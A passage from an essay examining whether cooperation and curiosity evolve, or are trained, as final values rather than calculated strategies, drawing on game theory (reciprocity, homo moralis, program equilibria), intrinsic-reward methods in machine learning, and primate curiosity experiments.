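Reciprocity needs repeated meetings, a way to recognize partners, comparable power, and gains from trade. If creatures meet only once, w is 0 and defection wins unless kinship, reputation or some other mechanism replaces reciprocity. A known last round can have the same effect. Perfectly rational players would defect in that round because nobody could punish them afterward. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. People playing long games of known length usually cooperate until near the end, so the argument assumes more rationality, or more confidence in each other's rationality, than humans have. Minds that reasoned more strictly might cooperate less in such games.

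If creatures can't recognize one another or remember past play, they can't direct their help toward cooperators. Defection is then the stable strategy, unless their surroundings group cooperators together, as in a network. Recognition can also help less when creatures can switch partners, because a cheat can exploit one partner after another. Reputation helps if news travels fast enough, but it requires a lot of memory and communication, and Nowak thinks only humans use it in its full complexity.

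Reciprocity also works only if each side loses something when the other withdraws its help. Suppose A grows so capable that it could do everything B does for it while giving up only 0.5 in payoff. B's help is then worth 0.5 to A, but helping B still lowers A's payoff by 1. Cooperation would require w to be greater than 1/0.5, or 2, which is impossible because w is a probability. If A can simply take what it wants, B's threat to stop cooperating gives A no reason to cooperate. Omohundro has this situation in mind when he lists theft and domination alongside trade as ways for a powerful agent to get resources.

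An imbalance of power doesn't always end cooperation. A grouper could swallow the small cleaner wrasse that picks parasites off it, but it usually lets the wrasse go, probably because the grouper will need cleaning again. The wrasse is safe as long as the grouper has no better way to get clean. For humans dealing with much more capable minds, the question is whether humans would still have anything to offer them.

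Finally, cooperation needs b to be greater than c. If the two are equal, all five rules fail. The first three would require a probability above 1, the network rule would require less than one neighbour each, and the group rule would require groups with no members. The rules also fail if a creature already has everything others could give it, since their help is then worth nothing to it.

The conditions for reciprocity don't often seem to occur together in nature. According to *Game theory in biology*, clear cases in animals are rare, and even famous examples such as vampire bats sharing blood are in dispute. In one experiment, pairs of blue jays didn't learn to cooperate when their rewards formed a prisoner's dilemma, but did when cooperating brought a bigger reward whatever the other bird did. Much animal cooperation may be like the second case, as when a bird joins a flock for its own safety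 and makes the others safer too. The review also covers coercion, which was more important than reciprocity according to an earlier survey of animal societies. So cooperative behaviour is common, which supports the first link in the optimistic argument, but much of it needs neither trust nor restraint.

### Behaviour without motive

All these models specify what creatures do and how many offspring they have as a result, but none specifies what the creatures want. Rapoport's tit-for-tat program is essentially one instruction to copy the opponent's last move. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* applies Nowak's five mechanisms to tumours, whose cells want nothing. Nowak begins with genes that cooperate in genomes and cells that cooperate in bodies.

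Identifying the rule an animal follows brings a biologist closer to its motive but doesn't settle what the motive is. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse*, a study of mothers that suckle one another's calves, distinguishes the rule "help someone who helped you" from "help anyone if someone has helped you". A mother could follow either rule because she was fond of the other mothers, expected something in return, or was acting out of habit.

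Two creatures can likewise play tit-for-tat from different motives. One might cooperate because it likes its partner, and the other because it works out each time that w is greater than c/b. Like the two machine civilizations, they behave the same way as long as cooperation benefits them. Selection favours neither unless partners can detect the difference in motive and act on it. Finding out when selection favours liking over calculation requires a model in which motives evolve as well as actions.

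## When a taste for cooperation beats calculation

The economists Güth and Yaari pioneered such models in 1992 with a method now called the *indirect evolutionary approach*. Each individual has preferences that may not match its own fitness. Its preferences determine what it does, everyone's actions together determine how many offspring each individual has, and the offspring inherit their parents' preferences. Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward has the same structure, except that their environments were grid worlds without preferences, while here each individual's environment consists largely of others whose preferences are evolving too.

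A preference can benefit its owner in two ways. It changes what its owner does, and if others can see it, it may also change what they do. Alger and Weibull (2013) point out in *Homo Moralis* that a firm can earn more profit if its manager's contract rewards sales as well as profit. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 3 per unit, and the price is 15 minus the total number of units for sale. If both managers care only about profit, each makes 4 units and each firm earns a profit of 16. Now suppose one firm pays its manager for sales revenue alone, and the rival knows this. The manager paid for revenue ignores the cost of production and makes 6 units. The rival cuts back to 3 because the extra units lower the price. The first firm's profit rises to 18, and the rival's falls to 9.

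But the rival can change its contract too. Both firms then make 5 units and earn 10 each, down from 16. The indirect approach therefore does not guarantee kind preferences, since a visible preference can spread because it makes others back down, and leave everyone worse off once everyone has it.

### Partners who can't hide their feelings

The economist Robert Frank applied this reasoning to honesty. A blush can embarrass you by exposing a lie, but Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that being known to blush can be a great advantage where people need to trust one another. He developed the argument in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of its examples, retold in Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, two friends are thinking of opening a restaurant. One will cook and the other will keep the books. The cook could exaggerate what the food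 cost, and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts.

Suppose two people could both profit from running an honest restaurant together, but each could cheat without the other ever finding out. The threat of ending the partnership can't keep them honest. If they care only about money, and know this about each other, they will not open the restaurant, but they can if they would feel terrible about cheating a friend. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, summarizes the idea that emotion works as a commitment device, with guilt holding people to a deal when a dispassionate calculation favours breaking it.

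The argument works only if honesty is a final value. Someone who is honest because it benefits him will cheat once he is sure of getting away with it, which is the situation his partner worries about. So when others can detect motives, selection can favour creatures that want to be good partners over creatures that calculate whether to be. This is a much stronger reason to expect cooperation to become a final value than the models of reciprocity give, because in those models creatures that like cooperating and creatures that calculate make the same moves.

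The same mechanism can favour nastier feelings. Collins notes that anger makes people punish those who cheated them, even when the punisher loses more than he gains. If others can see that someone has a violent temper, they will hesitate to cross him, so he may rarely have to act on it.

Frank's argument also doesn't imply that cheats will die out. Suppose honesty and cheating bring the same gains and losses as cooperating and defecting did in the earlier example, so that trusting brings 2 with an honest partner and −1 with a cheat. An honest person can give up 0.5 to check candidates carefully enough to find another honest person who has also checked, which leaves a gain of 1.5. Trusting a stranger without checking brings 2 − 3p on average, where p is the proportion of cheats, so checking is better only when more than one person in six is a cheat. Below that level, honest people stop checking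 and cheats do better than they do. Above it, honest people check, cheats can pair only with one another, and honesty does better, so the proportion of cheats stays around one in six.

### When nobody can see the preference

The result depends on how well others can detect preferences, because a blush would no longer work as a signal if cheats could blush on demand. If nobody can detect preferences and partners meet at random, a kind preference changes only its owner's behaviour. In the helping game with b = 3 and c = 1, a kind creature gives up 1 at every meeting, and its partners treat it no better than they treat anyone else.

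Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that self-interest, meaning a preference aimed directly at one's own fitness, prevails under these conditions. A working-paper version also covers visible preferences. In that case, when individuals interact in small groups, people who care about others' payoffs as well as their own can displace purely self-interested ones, and may do so from any starting point if the groups are large enough.

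Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied preferences that others can see some of the time. In one of their results, everyone defects until a few creatures appear that want to help only one another. If these creatures see a partner's preferences perfectly in just one meeting out of a hundred, they gain 2 whenever they recognize each other and do as well as the defectors the rest of the time, so universal defection is no longer stable.

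Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this depends on the signal being accurate. If the signal is almost uninformative, defection stays stable no matter how often creatures receive it. For example, a conditional helper might give a friendly sign 51% of the time and a defector 49% of the time. If one creature in a thousand is a helper, seeing the sign raises the chance that a creature is a helper from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.04 in 1,000. A creature that helped everyone who gave the sign would almost always be helping defectors. A reliable signal that creatures rarely receive therefore helps kindness evolve much more than a vague one they receive constantly.

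Most of these models treat the visibility of a creature's disposition as given, but it evolves too. Selection favors honest creatures that are easy to recognize and cheats that look honest, and the models don't show which would prevail.

### Homo moralis

Preferences that go beyond self-interest can also evolve when nobody else can observe them, provided that partners don't meet at random. Alger and Weibull measure how far meetings depart from random with an *index of assortativity*, σ (sigma). It is the probability that someone with a rare preference meets another person who has it, in the limit as the preference becomes vanishingly rare. The index is 0 when partners meet at random and 1/2 when they are siblings.

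Let π(x, y) be the payoff, in fitness, to someone who does x when the partner does y. Alger and Weibull define *homo moralis* as someone who acts to maximize

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The first payoff is the one she actually gets. The second, π(x, x), is the payoff she would get if her partner did the same as she does. The weight κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, is her *degree of morality*. At κ = 0 she is *homo oeconomicus*, who cares only about her own payoff. At κ = 1 she is *homo kantiensis*, who does whatever would work out best if everyone did it. The name refers to Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could will everyone to follow.

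Alger and Weibull's main result is that evolution selects the degree of morality equal to the index of assortativity, so that κ = σ. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Suppose nearly everyone does y, and a rare newcomer does x. The newcomer meets the majority with probability 1 − σ and its own kind with probability σ, so its average payoff is (1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x).
2. This is exactly what homo moralis maximizes when κ = σ.
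3. If the majority consists of such people, they are already doing what would be best for a rare newcomer. No newcomer can do better than to copy them, and one that acts differently does worse if the best action is unique.

The helping game from the previous section shows what this means in practice. Let x be how much she helps, from 0 to 1, and y how much her partner helps, so that her payoff is π(x, y) = by − cx. Then

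u(x, y) = (1 − κ)(by − cx) + κ(bx − cx) = (1 − κ)by + (κb − c)x.

She can't control y, so only the last term affects her choice. If κb > c, each bit of help increases her utility, so she helps as much as she can; if κb < c, she doesn't help at all. When κ = σ, the condition for helping becomes σb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with assortment in place of relatedness. Such a homo moralis therefore wants to perform the acts that spread under Hamilton's rule.

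*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull 2012), the earlier version of the paper, works out the index for several ways of bringing partners together. Putting each index into the formula above gives the smallest benefit for which help will evolve.

| Who meets whom | Index (σ) | Help evolves if |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers who meet at random | 0 | never |
| Business partners, one in five of whom picks a schoolmate who learned the same values | 0.2 | b > 5c |
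| Siblings, when half of all couples part after one child and have the next with someone else | 0.375 | b > 2.67c |
| Full siblings | 0.5 | b > 2c |
| Individuals that reproduce asexually, meeting their own siblings | 1 | b > c |

Schools and customs, as well as genes, can bring together people with the same values. A person's degree of morality can also vary with the situation. Selection will favour a high degree in someone's dealings with relatives at home and a low one in their dealings with strangers at the market.

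In other games, homo moralis may cooperate only some of the time. In Alger and Weibull's example, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma pays 7 for defecting against a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 2 for cooperating with a defector. Homo moralis always defects if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperates if κ is at least 2/3. At 1/2, the value for siblings, homo moralis cooperates two times in three.

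When σ is above 0 and people's payoffs depend on what others do, a population of purely selfish individuals, or homo oeconomicus, can be invaded in a large class of games. Selfishness is not a disadvantage in activities where other people's behaviour doesn't affect the payoff. Alger and Weibull also say that homo moralis behaves broadly as people do in laboratory experiments, where many subjects give money to strangers and contribute to common funds, but they leave a careful test to others.

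The theorem is limited in two ways as an account of values. It concerns a population in which the moral preference is already common, and doesn't guarantee that the preference would spread from a few individuals. And because preferences are unobservable in the model, selection can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same acts. Someone who helps her sister out of love and someone who helps after computing σb − c will have the same number of offspring. Alger and Weibull allow for this by comparing homo moralis only with types that behave differently. Their theorem shows why selection would make creatures act as if their relatives and neighbours mattered. Explaining why they would care, rather than calculate, requires something else, such as the limited foresight of animals or Frank's observant partners.

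### Doing the right thing or caring about the partner

Homo moralis doesn't care about her partner as such, unlike an ordinary altruist, who maximizes her own payoff plus some fraction of her partner's. In the helping game the two behave identically if that fraction equals κ, but Alger and Weibull describe a game, suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which the two behave differently.

Two players each choose A or B. If one chooses A and the other B, the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both choose A, each gets 0.5, and if both choose B, they get nothing. In a country where everyone always chooses A, an altruistic visitor chooses B, which gives her host 2 and herself 1. A selfish visitor also chooses B, since 1 is better than 0.5. Homo kantiensis does what would be best if everybody did it, which is to choose A at random 60% of the time. On average her host gets 1.1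 and she gets 0.7, and both would have been better off if she had looked at what the host was doing and chosen B.

It matters which of these evolves, because a species that followed rules out of principle would be different to deal with from one that cared about its partners. Alger and Weibull's 2013 paper suggests that the principled kind evolves. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, argue that it doesn't. In some games homo moralis has no equilibrium with a newcomer, so the model doesn't predict how either would behave. Alger and Weibull's definition of evolutionary stability requires the majority to do better than the newcomer in every equilibrium, so a majority automatically counts as stable when there are none.

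Akdeniz and colleagues closed the loophole by letting players randomize, which they could do in two ways. In the first, moral individuals and altruists sometimes behave differently, but wherever they do, altruists can invade a moral population and not vice versa. In the second, nobody can invade the moral population, but altruists could then behave in all the same ways, so the two types barely differ. Letting partners take different roles led to the same two outcomes. Their objection doesn't undermine the case against pure selfishness, but it makes ordinary concern for the partner at least as likely a result as Kantian principle.

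### Agents that can read each other

Frank's partners need a conscience because they have no other way to bind themselves. The philosopher David Gauthier (1986) proposed that reason could bind them instead. His *constrained maximizer* wants only to do well for herself. She cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain more by cheating them, and defects against everyone else. If others can partly see her disposition, she gets into partnerships that a plain maximizer would miss.

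Whether a constrained maximizer does better than a plain one depends on how well she reads people. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers and the usual payoffs apply. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a plain maximizer fools a constrained one. A constrained maximizer averages p − q/2 and a plain one averages 3q/2, so the constrained one does better if p is more than twice q. If only a tenth of the population were constrained, p would have to be more than six times q.

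Once her partner has committed himself, a person who wants only to do well for herself would gain by cheating. If she doesn't cheat, she seems to want something else too, such as to keep her word. *Emotions as strategic signals*, a review of Frank's theory, interprets him as relying on a version of Gauthier's idea, calls the criticism of that idea devastating, and asks how much of the theory can survive without it. The emotions in Frank's theory can at least hold people to a deal, but they do so by giving people something new to value for its own sake.

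A computer program can bind itself without a taste for cooperation. Suppose A and B each write a program to play the helping game once, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If B submits the same program, both gain 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gains nothing at best. Neither can do better by changing programs, so they cooperate in a single meeting between strangers, where the earlier models predicted defection. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of solution a *program equilibrium*. It avoids the difficulty with Gauthier's maximizer because the program can't reconsider later. Two paperclip maximizers could cooperate this way without valuing cooperation at all.

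A rule that compares code letter by letter is fragile, since one extra space would turn cooperation into defection. Programs could simulate each other instead, but if each simulates the other simulating it, neither ever finishes. To avoid this, each program can cooperate outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulate the other and copy its choice. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 steps on average, and two such programs always cooperate. A program that always defects would gain only 0.15 from one of them.

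Reading code doesn't guarantee fair terms either. B could submit a program that cooperates half the time, and only with programs that always cooperate with it. A would then do better to give in, getting 0.5 to B's 2.5, than to refuse and get nothing. Whoever commits first has the advantage, as with Press and Dyson's extortion strategies against an opponent who adapts.

### Minds that others can read or copy

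If minds can inspect one another, they meet Frank's condition more fully than humans can, because a machine that loved its partners could prove it and no cheat could fake the proof. But inspection also makes love less necessary. People look for signs of character because they can't see what a partner will do in each situation. An inspector who can read a partner's decision rule doesn't need to know whether the partner likes following it. For exchanges that both sides can specify in advance, a calculating agent with a verified commitment is as good a partner as a friend. The calculating agent also wastes no resources on those who will not help in return, so selection would not favour the friend.

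The restaurant is harder, because the cook and the bookkeeper will meet thousands of chances to cheat that no agreement foresaw. Concern for the partner covers these cases, which even a long list of rules would miss. Having a mind's complete code is also different from understanding it. An inspector who couldn't predict everything a complicated mind would do might still learn something about its goals, and prefer a partner whose goals included keeping its commitments. Bostrom's agent, which adopts promise-keeping as a final goal and lets others verify the change, combines the two routes. But verification has to continue if the agent can rewrite itself after the inspection.

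It seems likely, then, that minds that others can read would use conditional commitments for most routine dealings, and that selection would favour final values mainly in long, open-ended partnerships. Even there, inspection rewards loyalty to partners, which is much narrower than kindness.

Copying changes the index of assortativity, σ. Among copies that deal only with one another, σ is 1, as it is for asexual siblings, and evolution favours a preference for cooperating whenever b is greater than c. This requires neither affection nor inspection. But σ depends on whom the copies meet, not on how many there are. A million copies of one mind would have an index near 0 in their dealings with strangers. Since the degree of morality can differ between kinds of dealing, the copies could be selfless with one another and behave like homo oeconomicus towards everyone else.

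## Curiosity as a drive and curiosity as a calculation

Frank argues that partners reward people who care about them, which is a reason to expect cooperation to become a final value. The things people investigate can't reward anyone for caring. A bored geologist and a fascinated one will get the same age for a rock if they run the same test. If selection or training makes minds love knowledge, it is probably because such minds investigate better than minds that calculate when investigating is worthwhile.

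The word "curiosity" can mean investigating, being driven to investigate, or valuing knowledge for its own sake. A tax inspector who goes through a firm's accounts is investigating, even if she would rather not. A kitten that climbs into every new box has a drive, because it wants to look inside without working out what it will gain by looking. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake may feel no drive to investigate a particular subject, like a voter who finds astronomy dull but is glad that his taxes pay for telescopes.

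*Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* discusses Carruthers and Williams's account of curiosity as a feeling that takes the form of a question, such as "where is the food?", and makes an animal search as fear makes it run. An animal can have this feeling without knowing that it is ignorant. The drive is already a final value, though a modest one, because the animal wants the answer without considering what it is for.

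### What a piece of information is worth

An agent without a drive to be curious can instead calculate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do by deciding with the information than without it.

Suppose a player has ten pulls to divide between two levers. Lever A pays 0.6 every time. Lever B pays either 1 every time or nothing every time, and the player thinks the two are equally likely. On average B pays 0.5 a pull, so a player who could not learn from the results would pull A ten times and get 6.

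But one pull of B shows which kind of lever it is. That pull brings 0.5 on average, 0.1 less than A. Half the time she finds that B pays 1, and she gets an extra 0.4 on each of the nine remaining pulls, or 3.6 in all. The other half of the time she goes back to A and gains nothing more. The average gain is therefore 1.8, so trying B leaves her 1.7 better off on average. After that, exploring has no value, because she already knows everything that could change her choice.

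Resolving the same uncertainty can be worth a lot or nothing, depending on what she can do with the answer. With only one pull left, testing B would cost her 0.1 on average, and she couldn't use what she learned. If B paid either 0.5 or nothing, no result could make it better than A, so she should never test it. If someone offered to tell her what B pays before she began, she should pay at most 0.3, because she would average 8 if she knew in advance and 7.7 if she found out for herself.

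Researchers call her problem the *explore–exploit trade-off*. *Primate Orbitofrontal Cortex Codes Information Relevant for Managing Explore–Exploit Tradeoffs* (Costa and Averbeck, 2020) describes it as choosing between options of known value and unfamiliar ones. If the levers could change without warning, she would have to test the worse one again from time to time. So a changing world can keep someone who explores only for the expected reward investigating for a long time, though only while enough pulls remain to make the tests worthwhile.

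### Building a drive into a machine

Engineers often give machines curiosity as a drive because the machines lack the information to calculate which actions are best. A robot that gets a reward only when it finds its way out of a maze may wander for a very long time before it gets any, and until then it cannot tell which moves are better. The usual remedy is an *intrinsic reward*, a reward for an activity itself, such as encountering something new. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward at each step as r = rᵉ + βrⁱ, where rᵉ is the reward for the task, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts.

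Early versions rewarded surprise. The machine predicted what it would see next, and the further off its prediction was, the larger its reward. Suppose such a machine can watch three screens. One always shows 0, another alternates between 0 and 1, and the third shows the results of coin tosses. The machine soon leaves the constant screen, watches the alternating one until it has learned the pattern, and then watches coin tosses indefinitely, because it will always be wrong about half of them. This is called the *noisy-TV problem*, because such a machine can end up watching static on a television. The problem is worse if the machine has the remote control and can turn on the static itself.

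The machine treats two kinds of uncertainty as the same. With more data it could learn to predict the alternating screen, but no amount of data will help it predict a fair coin. One solution is to reward *learning progress*, the rate at which its errors shrink. The machine then gets a reward from the alternating screen while it is learning the pattern, and no reward from the coin tosses.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more general version, *compression progress*, which measures learning by how much the machine can shorten its record of everything it has seen. A thousand digits from the alternating screen take up a thousand bits if the machine stores them one by one, but only a few dozen once it has found the rule. The machine is rewarded once for the bits it saves. A record of a thousand coin tosses never gets much shorter, so it brings little reward. *Sampling Is Not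 Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-authored, describes this history as a shift from what surprises an agent to what it is coming to understand.

A machine with this reward watches a screen until it has nothing more to learn from it, whereas the player with the levers stops exploring once nothing she could learn would change her choice. The machine may therefore keep learning things that have no use. These machines value learning for its own sake in the same limited sense that Singh and colleagues' agents valued opening boxes. The machines' designers, however, want them to learn only because learning helps with the task.

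Learning progress is hard to measure in practice. Hou and colleagues use two networks. The first predicts what the machine will see next, and the second estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the first network's current error. They prove, with simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this reward is zero exactly when the machine has learned nothing. In noisy versions of a 3D maze and several Atari games, their machine explored more of the maze and scored higher in the games than earlier methods. They still describe robust exploration amid noise as an open problem. Most methods need either strong assumptions about the world or a great deal of data to tell ignorance from randomness.

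A machine can also investigate without any such drive. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that today's language-model agents explore by chance. The agent's network stays fixed while it works, so its discoveries change the text in front of it but not its underlying model of the world. They reserve the word "curious" for systems that meet four conditions:

1. The system predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
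2. It improves those predictions from what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for what they will teach it.
4. It keeps what it has learned after the text it learned it from is gone.

In their example, two agents study a new material. One thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other works out which experiment would best distinguish between its hypotheses, runs it, and uses the result to choose the next.

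They leave open whether a fixed network could do some of this learning internally as it reads. Their conditions also don't distinguish curiosity as a drive from curiosity as a calculation, since the agent with the well-chosen experiments might be studying the material only to make better paperclips. Amayuelas and colleagues add a fifth condition for open-ended curiosity, that the agent decides for itself what to investigate, but a paperclip maximizer could meet that condition by choosing whichever questions would yield the most paperclips.

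### Animals that pay for news they can't use

An experimenter can tell a drive from a calculation by offering information that has no use and seeing whether anyone gives up a reward for it. *Comparative curiosity*, a study of great apes and children, describes a strict definition along these lines. An animal is curious only if it gives up a reward for information, gains no strategic benefit from that information, and gives up more when there is more to learn.

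Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) ran such a test with two macaques in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, though the monkeys did not have to give up any water for the information. On each trial, a monkey chose between two coloured targets by looking at one of them. A few seconds later it got a large or a small drink of water, with equal chance whichever target it chose. Choosing one colour brought up a symbol that showed which drink was coming, while choosing the other brought up a meaningless symbol. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other chose it nearly always.

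The monkeys might have used the information to prepare their mouths for the drink. To rule this out, the researchers added a second symbol that always revealed the size of the drink well before it came. The monkeys could then choose only between learning at once and learning slightly later, and they still preferred to learn at once. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices. Brain cells that respond to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information, and more strongly in the monkey with the stronger preference.

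*Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, 2015) found that monkeys reliably gave up water to learn early how a gamble had turned out. They accepted winnings up to 25% smaller, and were more curious when the stakes were higher, according to Innovations Report's *Curious Monkeys Share Our Thirst for Knowledge*. Mice also gave up water for information about a coming reward (Bussell, Badman and colleagues, 2023, *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*). The review *To know or not to know?* reports that humans and monkeys want information more when they are more uncertain, which also gives some support to the last requirement in *Comparative curiosity*.

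But the monkeys may simply have liked good news. Suppose a symbol that promises a large drink brings a monkey 3 units of pleasure, a symbol that promises a small one brings 1 unit of disappointment, and a meaningless symbol brings nothing. The informative colour then brings 1 unit of pleasure on average, so the monkey will choose it even if it doesn't care about knowledge. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka say that their experiment can't rule this out. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* suggests that monkeys looking for cues about a reward have both motives.

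Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* by running an experiment without rewards. They gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game like hide-and-seek, in which either of two buttons made a puppet appear. The puppet's position was more predictable with one button than with the other. When the monkeys could perceive the difference, their choices shifted toward moderately unpredictable positions and away from nearly predictable or highly unpredictable ones. A preference for learning progress, but not for surprise alone, would produce this pattern.

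Some animals seem to want variety more than understanding. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), which compares intrinsic-reward methods with the behaviour of fruit flies, cites studies in which animals still preferred a stimulus, or came to like it more, after they knew how it worked. Such an animal might be content with the noisy television.

People want useless information. According to *Counterfactual curiosity*, adults accepted costs after a round of a balloon-pumping game to learn how much further they could have gone before the balloon burst. In a card game, 75% of four- and five-year-olds used pretend X-ray glasses at least once to look at the card they hadn't chosen, and they looked just as often when they couldn't replay the round.

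These results make it likely that curiosity is a final value in several species, but they are weaker evidence that it is convergent. Mice, monkeys and humans inherited similar reward systems from a common ancestor, so their shared desire for information may have evolved once rather than three times. The monkeys' curiosity was also very narrow. They gave something up to learn about their own next drink, which is very different from wanting to know how the universe began.

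### Orangutans in the forest and in the zoo

Living conditions also strongly affect how much curiosity an animal shows. Forss, Schuppli and colleagues (2015), in *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans*, placed unfamiliar objects on platforms in the forest canopy and filmed how wild orangutans responded. The orangutans gradually came closer as the objects became familiar, but avoided touching them through many encounters over several months. Zoo orangutans approached the same objects at once.

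Schuppli, Nellissen and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans' curiosity*, hung something more tempting in the trees, a hollow log filled with forest honey, and watched 23 wild orangutans over 170 trials. The animals looked at the log in 68% of trials and approached it in 64%, but touched it in only 8%, using a tool in nearly half of those cases. Young orangutans looked for almost four minutes on average, mothers for under two, and the adult males tested for about half a minute. Orangutans also looked longer when a companion approached the log and when the forest had more fruit.

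Wild and zoo orangutans differ in more than their fear of strange things. Laumer, Kansal and colleagues (2025), in *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects*, compared about 12,000 instances of Sumatran orangutans examining everyday objects. Zoo orangutans explored more often and used 123 different exploratory actions, compared with 63 in the wild. They also did more with the natural objects that both groups had. In the wild, exploration fell almost to nothing at around age eight, when young orangutans stop suckling and have to feed themselves. Exploration in the zoos did not fall in this way at that age.

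Zoo animals may be more curious than wild ones because they are safe and well fed. *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* describes two versions of this explanation, in which captive animals have more free time or more spare energy. Zoo orangutans also have toys designed to interest them and people to learn from. Damerius, Forss and colleagues (2017), in *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans*, found that among 103 captive orangutans, those more oriented toward humans did better on a problem-solving task. Comparisons of wild and zoo animals don't show how much each factor contributes.

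Wild orangutans seem to have a capacity for curiosity that they rarely use, because exploring is dangerous and takes time away from feeding. A biologist who watched only wild animals would underestimate how curious a species could become once it was secure. A drive that appears mostly in safety would do little to help an animal survive in the wild, and selection can't have shaped it for life in a zoo. Its expression there is a by-product of a drive that was useful in smaller amounts.

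### The argument that curiosity isn't convergent

Yudkowsky and Soares think the curiosity that evolution gave humans is only one of many ways to make a mind learn. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that an AI could want to learn without delighting in discovery. They expect the first AIs that can run their own experiments to use some method other than human curiosity or a pure calculation of the value of information. They think a superintelligence would most likely calculate, because it would then never be distracted by useless puzzle games.

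They consider the objection that curiosity leads to discoveries that calculation would miss. Suppose you notice an odd patch of dirt, have no reason to think it matters, dig anyway because you want to know, and find treasure. They reply that a mind without curiosity could notice that odd things sometimes turn out to be valuable for unforeseen reasons, and make it a policy to check them whenever that takes little effort. It would always investigate a strange squawking noise in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured dirt only when it had time to spare. It could then improve the policy with experience.

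Yudkowsky and Soares add that human instincts are not especially good at this, because natural selection tuned them long before science existed. People were long satisfied with the explanation that Thor was throwing lightning bolts, and students today are often bored by the real explanation of lightning, though it is much more useful.

They argue the same about boredom. It keeps humans from getting stuck in a rut, but a mind that solves the explore–exploit problem gets the same benefit without it. Their example is a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and can't work out in advance which one that is. With a billion galaxies at its disposal, it might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe once each. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until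 the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but would have no reason to care.

The cheesecake eater is like the player with the levers, but on a vast scale. It explores a great deal, and might be the best food scientist in the universe for a million years, but it stops exploring when it knows enough. It also wouldn't give itself a taste for novelty. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to opening car doors, which people do to get into cars, and point out that nobody wishes for a drug that would make it delightful.

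This is a good argument that a mind without curiosity wouldn't acquire it just by becoming smarter. It is less useful for predicting which minds will be curious to begin with. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that language models may pick up some final values of this kind, and that an AI rewarded for exploring early in training might develop its own instincts and desires about information. Intrinsic-reward methods train machines this way. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the result would look much like human curiosity, and the machine that watches coin tosses forever is an example of how different it could be.

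### What calculation costs

Calculation is the most efficient method only if the calculating takes little effort. In the lever example, one pull removed all the uncertainty. Suppose each lever instead pays 1 or nothing on each pull, with a probability the player doesn't know. Every pull involves two choices and two possible results, so ten pulls can go in 4¹⁰, or about a million, different ways, and a hundred pulls in about 10⁶⁰. There are shortcuts for levers, because the order of wins and losses doesn't matter. A scientist choosing between experiments has no such shortcut, since each result may suggest experiments that nobody had thought of. No physical mind could work out the exact value of every possible inquiry, so even a superintelligence would have to approximate.

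Some benefits of curiosity are also impossible to estimate in advance. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to encrypt messages between computers. No ancient Greek could have estimated the probability of that use, because it depends on machines he had no concept of. Yudkowsky and Soares's policy of checking odd things helps with this problem, but a mind can improve a policy only after seeing results, and these took millennia. A mind that judged each branch of mathematics by its practical results so far might have abandoned number theory long before it became useful.

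A calculator might also have avoided the centuries that people spent on numerology out of the same fascination with numbers. The successes of that fascination are easier to remember than the failures. A calculator could imitate the useful part of curiosity by setting aside a small budget for research with no visible purpose, because such research has sometimes led to valuable results. It would treat the budget as an investment and cut it when the returns looked too low.

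So real minds need shortcuts, as the bird in Sorg and colleagues' experiments did when it could plan only a few steps ahead. But a shortcut doesn't have to be a final value. When AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go, decides which moves to examine, it gives a bonus to those it has examined least. The bonus guides its search, but its goal is only to win. An intrinsic-reward method makes the bonus part of the goal, so the machine will give up some of its task reward for something new.

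Whether a mind's curiosity is a drive or a calculation probably depends on whether it had drives before it could plan, as our ancestors did. A mind that plans well from the start can follow a rule like "look into new things" as a search habit and drop it when it stops being useful, so it is less likely to end up valuing curiosity for its own sake.

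## Intelligent animals that live mostly alone

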